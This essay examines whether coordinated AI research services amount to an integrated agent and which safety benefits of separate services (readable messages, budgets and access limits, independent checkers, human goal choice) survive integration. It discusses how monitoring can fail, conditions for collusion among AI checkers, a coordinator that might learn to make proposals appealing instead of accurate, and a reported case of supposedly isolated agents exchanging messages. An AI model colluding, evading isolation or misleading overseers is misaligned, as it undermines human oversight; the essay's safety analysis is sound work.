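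In a fixed pipeline, programmers have already made the decisions that a coordinator would make. The planner, coder and reviewer in Zettl and Gosmar's test worked in a set order, and the software that passed messages between them was a coordinator only in a minimal sense. A matching service resembles the system Drexler described in 2019, which finds the right service by comparing numerical representations. It needs information about what each service is good for, but it doesn't need to keep any record of a task after passing it on.

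A model that directs copies of itself meets far more of the criteria. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models coordinate, calls this kind of system an agent swarm and defines it by what the coordinator does. The coordinator plans the task, creates and coordinates subagents while the work is under way, and writes the final synthesis. It also sets each subagent's role, underlying model, tools and brief, so the subagents need not be copies. By this definition the coordinator decides how to divide the work, and it could hardly do that well without holding the goal and keeping a record of what the subagents have reported.

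Carlini's compiler team is an example of the shared board. Its goal, history and division of labour were spread across shared files and the separate choices of 16 agents, and no component was an integrated agent in charge of the project. The team as a whole might still have behaved like one, but the criteria can't show this because they apply to one component at a time.

### Why good coordination pulls knowledge into the centre

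The coordinator needs much of the competence of the service that made an error of meaning in order to catch it. It can notice the misread loss of 0.006 only if it knows roughly what losses small language models reach, which the analysis service should also have known. It has to know how a cosine schedule works to see why the schedule mustn't be longer than its training run. A coordinator that knew only which service does what would pass both errors along.

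A laboratory might try to keep this knowledge out of the coordinator by adding separate checkers. But the six stages form 15 pairs, and a checker for one pair has to understand both stages. Some mismatches also involve three stages, as when a plan calls for equal treatment of all schedules, the code provides it, and the training run undoes it by stopping early. The checkers' complaints would also differ greatly in importance. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received sound criticism but treated fatal faults much like minor ones. Somebody has to decide which complaints should stop the project, and that requires understanding the whole project.

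There is less pressure to concentrate understanding in the coordinator when work is easier to check than to do. A compiler, for example, finds errors in programs it cannot write. Because of such checks, no single agent had to understand all of Bun during its port to Rust, but fewer checks of this kind are available in research.

The coordinator also needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the project, but only the second has to take up context. If the coordinator and its subagents are copies of the same model, the coordinator already knows what a normal loss looks like, but it still has to read facts about the project. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a context length of 256,000 tokens for its tests. A coordinator with that window could read a 2,000-token summary from each of 100 subagents, using 200,000 tokens. If each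 subagent instead sent everything it had read and written, say 100,000 tokens, the total would be ten million.

A coordinator can match an integrated agent in competence long before it knows as much about the project. For example, it may recognise at once that a loss is wrong but never see the line of code that explains it. The failures of the teams with a leader in Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that gathering more information in one place doesn't always solve this problem.

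### Coordinators that learn from the final result

Developers can turn a capable model into a coordinator by writing a prompt. Moonshot went further with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and trained the model to coordinate. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through up to 1,500 coordinated steps, without predefined roles or workflows. During training, the coordinator learns to divide a task into subtasks that can run in parallel. Training doesn't change the subagents that carry them out.

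The subagents stay the same, so everything the system learns about working together is in the coordinator, and any improvement in the final result has to come from how it divides, assigns and combines the work. This is the clearest case so far of a coordinator that meets all five criteria, at least for tasks that fit its training.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of ways to train teams of agents, gives the reward as

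*r* = *r*<sub>perf</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>parallel</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>finish</sub>

The term *r*<sub>perf</sub> depends on how well the swarm did the whole task. The other two terms reward working in parallel and finishing subtasks, but their weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> fall to zero during training, so by the end only the overall result counts. Early on, a coordinator that divides the work gets some reward even when the final answer is wrong, which gives it a reason to try. Moonshot also measures progress in a way that exposes fake parallelism, where the coordinator starts subagents that add steps but don't help.

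Learning from the final result is an imprecise way to learn coordination. *Kimi K2.5* describes a method in which the model attempts the same problem several times. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and strengthens or weakens the choices in that attempt accordingly. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so every choice in the two successful attempts is strengthened with a weight of 0.5. If one of the successful attempts started ten subagents and seven found nothing, the algorithm also strengthens the choice to start those seven.

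Zhang explains that more runs of this kind don't fully solve the problem, because finding out whether a particular subagent helped requires comparing the run with another that was identical up to that point but didn't start the subagent. Ordinary training runs don't include such pairs. Training on many problems should still tend to reduce bad habits, but one final score for 1,500 steps gives little information about any single decision.

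The swarm's measured gains are moderate. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% as an ordinary single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that discarded old context when necessary reached 74.9%, so most of the improvement didn't require a team. On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts at once, one agent scored 72.7% and the swarm 79.0%. Some of the swarm's remaining lead may come from extra computation, since many subagents can read much more than one agent.

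Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. Zhang reports that K2.6 can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps, and that a preview version can also include people and other companies' agents. Outside industry, *ParaAgent* (2026) applies a similar principle to a single model that plans its own tool calls. Software scores how well the model planned each phase of the work, limits the reward for the final answer to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two. A good plan that leads to a wrong answer therefore gets nothing from this part of the reward.

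It's unclear how common such training is among the most widely used systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, run several agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement on whether they train models to coordinate. Among the 84 works and systems in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, eight direct the training signal at the coordinator and 23 at individual agents. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains a coordinator to decide when to stop. This gap is serious for research, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their ambitious ideas early.

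Learning from the whole outcome also requires a score for that outcome. Moonshot uses fixed rules to score tasks with checkable answers, and other models as judges for general tasks. A search question usually has a checkable answer, but a paper on a new learning rate schedule does not. The AI reviewer in those two rejected projects was also more lenient than the human authors. A coordinator could learn to get high scores from such a judge without learning to do good research. So the coordinators that best meet the training criterion were trained on tasks that are easier to score than a research project.

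### Assembling an agent from services

When AI services are easy to connect, people can use the connections to join them into a general agent as well as to help them work separately. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, made this point in a 2019 comment on Shah's summary of Drexler's report. He asked why nobody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and let the pair call on other services over the internet. Drexler had argued that fitting every ability into a single agent adds complexity, but Dai saw no reason why joining services should add much.

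The reply to Drexler's critics is that AI can make services easier to integrate, but this would also make it easier to assemble an integrated agent. If AI can write the interfaces between all the services in a research project, it can also write one between a planner and an executor. That interface might need to carry little more than a plan in one direction and progress reports in the other.

Drexler concedes in his report that AI services would lower the barriers to developing AGI, and that people will probably build it unless someone actively prevents them. But he disagrees with Dai about how hard AGI would still be to build, because he expects it to need conceptual breakthroughs that services don't. Dai asked why those breakthroughs should come later than the ones comprehensive services also need.

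Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't call Dai's pair an AGI agent. Nobody would have trained its two parts together, and the pair would work toward whatever its user requested, with no long-term goal of its own. Shah also admitted that the question was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

By the five criteria, Dai's pair could be an integrated agent without being an AGI agent. It gets its goal from the user, keeps the state of the project in the plan, and can revise the division of work whenever the executor reports back. Whether it catches mismatches depends on how good the planner is. Shah's point about joint training corresponds to the last criterion, and Kimi K2.5 partly supplies what was missing in 2019. Moonshot trained the coordinator on the results of the whole team but kept the subagents fixed. Each task ended with an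 answer, so this training would not be enough to produce a long-term goal.

### Directing experts without replacing them

People often coordinate work they couldn't do themselves. A hospital director can't perform every operation, and an architect may be unable to wire a house. They rely on track records, second opinions and questions whose answers they can compare. An AI coordinator could catch the mismatch between the schedule and the training run in the same way, by asking each service how many steps it is using. It wouldn't need to know anything about learning rates.

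A coordinator may not know what to ask. Experienced managers have learned from earlier failures which questions prevent trouble. A checklist, like an automatic test, covers only mistakes that someone has thought of. The coordinator depends on an expert to point out new ones, and the expert may not know enough about the other parts to see the problem. Human organisations can coordinate work without much expertise at the centre, but they spend heavily on testing and meetings to make up for it.

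The comparison with managers fits better or worse depending on the subagents. A hospital director can't replace a surgeon, but a model that directs copies of itself could do any of their jobs. It delegates to save time and keep contexts short. The comparison fits better when a coordinator directs models with different training or special tools, as *SwarmBench* allows and Moonshot's preview with agents from other companies may encourage. Such a coordinator might direct a model much better at proofs than it is. Like his case for dividing the work, Drexler's case for modest coordinators depends on the services having different abilities.

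Training on the final result doesn't always strengthen the coordinator either. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes subagents trained to search, plan or manage memory for a main model that stays frozen. The reward for one of them, a search agent called s3, is the main model's accuracy with s3's documents minus its accuracy with documents from a simple search. If the main model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly with s3's documents and 55% with those from the simple search, the average reward is 0.15. The search agent learns from the final answer, but it only searches and has no overall goal. Meeting the training criterion alone therefore doesn't make a component an integrated agent.

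### Many agents and no single will

A market coordinates many firms through prices, and no firm has to hold the goal or history of the whole economy. In Coase's account, firms exist alongside the market without replacing it. AI services could also coordinate without a central planner, by bidding for tasks or reading from a shared record. Even a laboratory that used an integrated agent for each experiment might connect the experiments through a market or a shared record.

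Drexler makes a related argument about systems of many agents. Economists often describe a rational agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to combine the utility functions of several agents into one, and that a system of rational agents need not maximise any such function. Voting gives a simple illustration. Suppose three services rank three possible follow-up experiments:

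| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Larger model | More runs | Other data |
| Training | More runs | Other data | Larger model |
| Analysis | Other data | Larger model | More runs |

Two of the three services prefer a larger model to more runs, two prefer more runs to other data, and two prefer other data to a larger model. Whichever experiment the laboratory picks, a majority would prefer another. Each service has a consistent ranking, but no set of scores for the three experiments could match the majority's preferences, because each score would have to be higher than the next in a circle.

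Drexler's more basic objection is that drawing a boundary around several agents and treating them as one assumes a restriction on communication that doesn't exist. Someone who deals with them can address either an agent or its competitor. Drexler also notes that services can compete for a task or criticise each other's proposals, which suits their user.

These arguments work well for a market of competing services but poorly for a swarm. A coordinator that makes the final decision can break the circle in the voting example by applying its own ranking. If the user talks only to the coordinator and the subagents report only to it, the system also has the restriction on communication that Drexler considers artificial. The "seamless interface" to all services that he envisions could have this effect. Zhang cites a warning in Anthropic's guidance on trustworthy agents that subagents make it harder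 for users to understand and steer a workflow once it is under way. A system with separate parts offers more choice than a single agent only if someone outside the system can reach those parts.

### A test for groups without a coordinator

Since the five criteria examine one component at a time, a group without a coordinator needs another test. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposed a way to tell whether a group of agents is merely a collection of individuals or an integrated whole. The agents play a game in which their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses, don't know how many players there are, and after each round learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

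Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 200, and each agent guesses 25. The total is 250, so they all go down by ten, which brings it to 150. If they all keep adjusting by ten in the same direction, the total will swing between 250 and 150. The group succeeds if five agents stay at 25 while the other five drop to 15. The agents need to share the goal but respond differently to the same feedback.

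Riedl measures this with information theory. The mutual information between two quantities, written *I*, is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Riedl uses "synergy" for information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. For example, a staircase lamp might have a switch at each end and be lit only when the two switches point in different directions. If both positions are random, you can't learn anything about whether the lamp is lit from one switch, but you can work it out from both, so the synergy is one bit. Redundancy is information that several sources each provide by themselves.

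One of the tests compares the group's total error with the individual guesses:

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *V*<sub>t</sub> is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*<sub>k,t</sub> is how far agent *k*'s guess lies from an equal share of the target. If *S* is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. *S* can also be negative in a coordinated group, because the sum counts the same information once for each agent that provides it. Riedl therefore adds tests on pairs and triplets of agents. Riedl also shuffles the agents' identities and shifts their guesses in time to see whether a result depends on who the agents are or on how they respond to each other.

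In the main experiments, groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 played under three conditions. With the instructions alone, their guesses showed synergy over time but little alignment between agents. When each agent received a persona with an occupation, personality and values, the agents developed stable differences. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, the differences became complementary and served the shared goal. No coordinator took part and no agent sent a message, so changing the prompts was enough to make a loose collection of agents more integrated. Larger groups did worse, as in the other tests of teams. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

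*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses these results and adds that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. The groups did better only when they had both, that is, when their members were aligned on the goal and contributed different things. A coordinator tries to achieve something similar with a common brief and separate tasks.

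Passing Riedl's test is still weak evidence that a group is an agent. The staircase lamp has a full bit of synergy, and nobody would call it an agent. The guessing game was also very simple, and Riedl doesn't claim that the groups played it better than a single agent would. The test can show that the members' behaviour fits together in ways that no single member explains. Something like this can also happen outside a guessing game. In August 2026, METR reported that a large number of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages and acted together.

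Shared feedback can also coordinate agents. In Riedl's game, "too high" and "too low" work somewhat like a price, since everyone receives the same signal and adjusts. Groves and Radner's single round of messages relied on a similar signal. A board does the same for a team of programmers, because each new failing test shows all of them where work remains. These signals use few resources and leave no component in charge, but they carry information only about the quantity that somebody chose to measure. A signal giving the final loss of every schedule wouldn't reveal that one comparison was unfair.

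### Broad and still bounded

Within a single research project, a model that directs copies of itself meets most of the criteria for an integrated agent. It differs from a single agent mainly in that its copies do some of the work in parallel, in separate contexts, and return summaries. This still affects speed and errors, but it no longer supports the idea that bounded services do research without an integrated agent.

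Drexler can accept much of this, because he separates how much a system knows from how much it tries to do. His example is a system that uses superintelligent predictions of what people would approve of to drive a car to a place the user has chosen. Likewise, a coordinator could understand all six stages of the learning-rate experiment and still stop when it delivers the paper or uses up its budget. It would then be both a service and an integrated agent. Drexler adds that a service needn't try to expand its own abilities, since that is the job of the services that develop others.

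Laboratories may gradually loosen these bounds for convenience. A laboratory that likes the first paper will probably ask for a second experiment, and the coordinator will do it better if it remembers the first. After a year, the coordinator might hold the goals, history and unfinished ideas of a whole research programme, although nobody decided to build a permanent agent. Each extension would save some coordination work because the laboratory wouldn't have to write another brief.

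Drexler warns about this kind of gradual change in his report, though he doesn't discuss this example. He writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents" (CAI stands for comprehensive AI), and elsewhere that no bright line separates agents from non-agents. He therefore recommends studying both how to design stable, transparent systems and how agents might emerge from them by accident.

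The five criteria show some of a coordinator's movement towards the integrated agent, though they don't draw a line between the two either. A coordinator that starts to keep notes between projects has moved in that direction, even if its model and subagents are the same. Laboratories have a fair amount of control over this step because, as Drexler points out, a digital system can keep the memory it uses for one task separate from what it learns over time. A laboratory can therefore decide which notes to keep when a project ends.

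## Which safety benefits of separate services survive cheap integration?

Drexler expects several safety benefits from separate services. People can control what each system remembers, inspect what the services pass to each other, limit each task, have independent systems check the work, and choose the goals themselves. All of this takes effort, so some of the work of coordinating separate services is done for safety. A checker that hasn't seen the author's reasoning has to read the plan and the code for itself, and a service that forgets everything after each task needs a new brief for the next one.

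There are two ways to reduce the work of coordinating AI services. AI can write the briefs and read the code more efficiently, which leaves the services as separate as before. Or developers can remove some of the separation, for example by letting services share memory and internal states. Shah's objection that closer integration makes a system more opaque applies to the second approach. He argued that people would find it harder to work out what a particular service cannot know and to notice malicious behaviour, and that the safety advantages no longer apply when the services aren't modular enough.

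Modularity is a matter of degree. One reader of the exchange imagined a translation service and a keyboard's auto-correction that share a language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah agreed that such cases lie between his two extremes, but he expected the shared representation to become harder for people to read as it adapted to the services. The four benefits may therefore weaken at different points as services become more integrated.

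### Reading what services pass on

Drexler assumes that the inside of a neural network may remain hard to understand, so he proposes controlling what goes into and out of each component. Developers decide what information a component receives, and they can monitor what it passes on. He points out that a component can't transfer information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages, so limiting what one component receives also limits what others can learn from it.

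In the learning-rate experiment, the laboratory might not want the analysis service to know which schedule the laboratory invented, because this could bias the analysis. A separate measuring service could receive two saved models labelled A and B and report their losses. It has no information that identifies the new schedule, so even its internal state can't reveal which one it is. But if the training service sends its internal state directly to the analysis service, that state includes a representation of the code, which shows which schedule is which.

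General language models weaken control over what information each service has. Drexler's argument requires the information to be missing from a component's training as well as from its inputs, and a model trained on text about most subjects has most general knowledge. The laboratory can still withhold facts about the project, but services find each other's mistakes more easily when they can all read the full logs.

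Readable messages also take more tokens than passing internal states directly between copies of one model, and they often lead to less accurate results. Suppose a project uses five million tokens and its services exchange 50 messages of 2,000 tokens each. Writing them takes 100,000 tokens, or 2% of the total, and a monitor that reads them all processes another 100,000. A loss of accuracy could easily increase token use by more than that. If 70% of projects succeed with internal states and 65% with text, the laboratory needs about 8% more attempts with text for the same number of successes.

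These numbers are invented, but the laboratory would clearly bear the whole cost of readable messages, while much of the benefit of discovering a dangerous plan would go to everyone else. A competitor that gave up readable messages would save that money. Laboratories will probably keep messages in text where it helps engineers find faults, and elsewhere only if customers or regulators insist on it.

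Models from different companies can't readily use each other's internal states, so text is still the easiest format for exchanges between them. People also need to read the results. Readable interfaces are therefore most likely to survive at the edges of a system and most at risk within teams of identical agents, which make many of the detailed decisions.

A laboratory could send an internal state with a text summary, but the receiver would act on the state, so the summary might leave out whatever mattered. Drexler suggests training another network to extract a particular kind of information from a representation. If that network can tell from the analysis service's input which schedule is new, the information has leaked. This tests for one kind of information at a time, and Drexler doesn't claim that it works on representations that a system has deliberately made hard to read.

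He also suggests watching which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning. This monitoring needs only a record of the requests, so it works whatever the message format. It stops working if a single general model can do the chemistry without calling another service.

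Even plain text may be too much for people to read. During the Bun port, agents wrote code much faster than anyone could read it. Other AI systems would do most of the inspection, so its value depends on how independent those systems are.

### Limits on time, money and access

Limits on a task survive integration better than readable messages do, because a laboratory can set them from outside. Drexler argues that competitive services must deliver results with limited time and resources, and that this pressure tends to exclude resource-intensive activities that don't help with the task. Kirgis and colleagues set such limits by giving each of their integrated agents a deadline and a budget.

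The same experiment shows a weakness in the argument about competition. The agents left most of their budget unspent, so the budget put little pressure on them to avoid waste. A laboratory can set a tight budget for a service that averages the numbers in a log because it knows roughly what the job costs. An integrated agent working on an open research question needs a looser budget because nobody knows in advance what the work will cost.

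Separate spending limits also contain faults. If six services have $500 each, one that gets stuck in a loop can waste at most $500, while an integrated agent with the same total budget could waste all $3,000. Separating access also limits mistakes. The literature service needs the internet but not the rented computers, and the training service needs the computers but not the internet. An integrated agent needs both, so it could publish the laboratory's unpublished code by mistake.

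A coordinator can have this combined access indirectly, even if each subagent has only the permissions it needs, because it can tell one subagent to read the code and another to post text online. The laboratory could require approval for anything that passes from one to the other, but this brings back some of the coordination work that integration was meant to remove. Limits also depend on enforcement. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged messages anyway.

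### Conditions that make collusion easier

Drexler's case for independent checkers comes from engineering, where people compare competing proposals, ask outsiders to review them and have a "red team" attack the design. These practices require independent evaluators. He acknowledges a common argument that powerful AGI agents with the same knowledge and objectives would behave almost identically, which would make them useless as checks on each other. He expects services to avoid this problem because developers can easily make them diverse.

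He also argues that people can use systems they don't trust individually, as long as the systems can't cooperate in deceiving them. His report lists five conditions that make collusion easier. The table compares these conditions with the effects of integrating services by removing the separation between them.

| Condition that helps collusion | Likely effect of closer integration |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Stronger agents do larger parts of the work, so fewer take part |
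| Partial collusion is enough | No direct effect; it depends on whether one critic can stop a plan |
| The systems are similar | Laboratories prefer copies of one model, which can share internal states |
| They make repeated decisions that all can observe | Shared boards and lasting memory make this more common |
| They all know that these conditions hold | Copies that read the same notes are more likely to know |

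Closer integration makes four of the five conditions more likely but guarantees none of them. Drexler recommends using many diverse proposers and critics, giving each only the information its task needs, and starting every task with a copy that has no memory of earlier ones. AI-written briefs make this arrangement less work. Common text standards also make it easier to add a critic from another company, so easier integration can support independence if developers use it that way.

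### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Checkers can make the same mistakes without colluding if they share misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

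Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the other. Pairs of more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. So buying the checker from another company gives less independence than one might hope.

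Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

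The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and wrong on 29 of those. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors reflect a different reading of a sentence from most people's. The judges' errors were similarly correlated in a test where they chose the better of two answers.

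Models can also make the same errors on questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Suppose a tenth of a laboratory's analyses are wrong and each checker misses a fifth of the wrong ones. With one checker, 2% of all analyses are wrong and go unnoticed. A second, independent checker would reduce this to 0.4%. But if the checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.391, as the judges' errors did, both miss about 10% of the wrong analyses instead of 4%, which leaves about 1% of all analyses wrong and unnoticed. The second checker then halves the unnoticed errors instead of cutting them by four-fifths.

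Shared errors are much rarer in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on six of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six were genuine errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had learned. AI checkers in a laboratory will therefore probably be better at finding a slip in a calculation than at questioning a practice common across the field, such as an unfair way of tuning the rival schedule.

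*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) builds on Kohli's measure and argues that an average correlation can hide the value of an extra check, because the check matters most in the few cases where one vote decides the result. The paper looks for a check that uses a different source of evidence.

Most of these studies compare answers to the same question, whereas a checker judges work that another model has already done. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes this difference and cites a test of fifteen models in which a stronger model's errors were much harder to detect than a weaker one's. Better models can still leave fewer unnoticed errors overall. If the share of wrong analyses falls from 10% to 2% while the share of these that a checker misses rises from 20% to 50%, unnoticed errors fall from 2% of all analyses to 1%. But the checker contributes less, and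 the laboratory depends more on the model that did the work.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the reviewer's ability rather than its independence. A small model from another company was no better than a copy of Opus 4.6. The exact figures are uncertain because the study is by a single researcher and the records of the same-model reviews are incomplete.

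The best evidence on reviews of research papers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were points no human had raised. But two AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Adding one AI reviewer to a group of human reviewers is therefore valuable, but several AI reviewers add less than their number suggests.

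Checks are more independent when they use different evidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself, so it is likely to repeat the code author's misunderstanding. For the new schedule, a service that receives only the plan and repeats the training run is a better check than a second reader of the same log. Cheap integration makes this easier to organise, but the training still costs money.

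### Who chooses the goal

Drexler expects people to keep control of major decisions because they have little reason to give it up. In missile guidance or financial trading, deciding slowly can mean losing, so competition pushes people to let AI act, but strategic decisions allow more time. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also approve in advance how the system should respond to sudden events.

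Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) turns this into a way of organising AI. Drexler contrasts an open agency with a unitary agent, which forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out itself. An open agency divides the work into four roles, much like the organisation he later described in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. In the learning-rate experiment, they could look like this:

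1. Proposing. Several models receive the laboratory's question and each suggests a plan. One might test the new schedule on one large model, and another on many small ones. The laboratory discards most of the plans.
2. Evaluating. Other models compare the plans and look for flaws, such as a badly tuned rival schedule.
3. Choosing. People select a plan with the help of these evaluations.
4. Executing. Agents carry out the plan in steps, with a schedule and a budget, while separate systems monitor the results and suggest revisions.

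Goals enter as prompts, so a proposer has no lasting goal to defend. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, so one very capable AI system could fill every role. He thinks a single agent is fine for narrow tasks such as driving a car, but warns against merging planning, strategic decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process.

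A coordinator that meets all five criteria for an integrated agent can therefore work inside an open agency. It could propose plans, carry out the chosen one, divide the work among subagents and revise the division when something fails. It becomes incompatible with the open agency model if it also selects the plan, summarises the critics' objections or audits its own results, because people would then see only what the coordinator reports about itself.

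Even if the roles stay separate, a coordinator rewarded in training whenever people accept its proposals may learn to make them appealing instead of accurate. Drexler recommends that advisers present options with their costs, benefits and risks, without steering people towards a particular choice. Developers could instead reward the coordinator for how accurately its proposals predicted the results of the plans people chose, though this is slow when each result takes weeks.

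Like human review, human choice takes up a growing share of the time as AI speeds up the work, so skipping it becomes more tempting. Drexler argues that people can choose quickly from a good set of options, but a quick choice depends heavily on whoever proposed the options. If all the proposers share a misconception, every plan may include the same unfair comparison, and copies of the same model may not point it out. People can also stay formally in charge while objecting less, as the human reviewers did when they approved more and more code without comment.

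Important choices also arise after work has begun. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious ideas without any person deciding that they should. An open agency could treat such a change as a new proposal and send it back for selection. This would keep people in control of the project's direction, but each new selection would add a delay that better interfaces can't remove.

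### Opaque systems with limited goals

Shah separated two questions that people often combine. One is whether AI systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and integrated. The other is whether an opaque, integrated system would pursue long-term goals of its own. He expected integrated systems to outcompete modular ones, but found it plausible that the integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans. In that case, losing the benefits of modularity would not automatically bring the danger people associate with AGI agents.

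Drexler's example of machine translation supports this. A translation system learns from an enormous range of text and may need to know about sport, law and chemistry, yet it only translates, and nobody has to restrict its knowledge to keep it on task.

Running a research project is less like translation than this comparison suggests, because a coordinator has to plan over days and respond to unexpected results. Shah thought the classic risks come from the kind of optimisation that lets humans quickly do well in an unfamiliar field, though he admitted he didn't understand it well. A good research coordinator may need similar optimisation. Shah would also still worry about inner optimisers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve a different objective from the one their developers trained them on.

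Drexler's inspection methods would help detect such an objective. If a laboratory can't read the messages inside an integrated system, it has to rely more on what the system does, for example by checking whether the coordinator uses money, computers or access that the project doesn't need.
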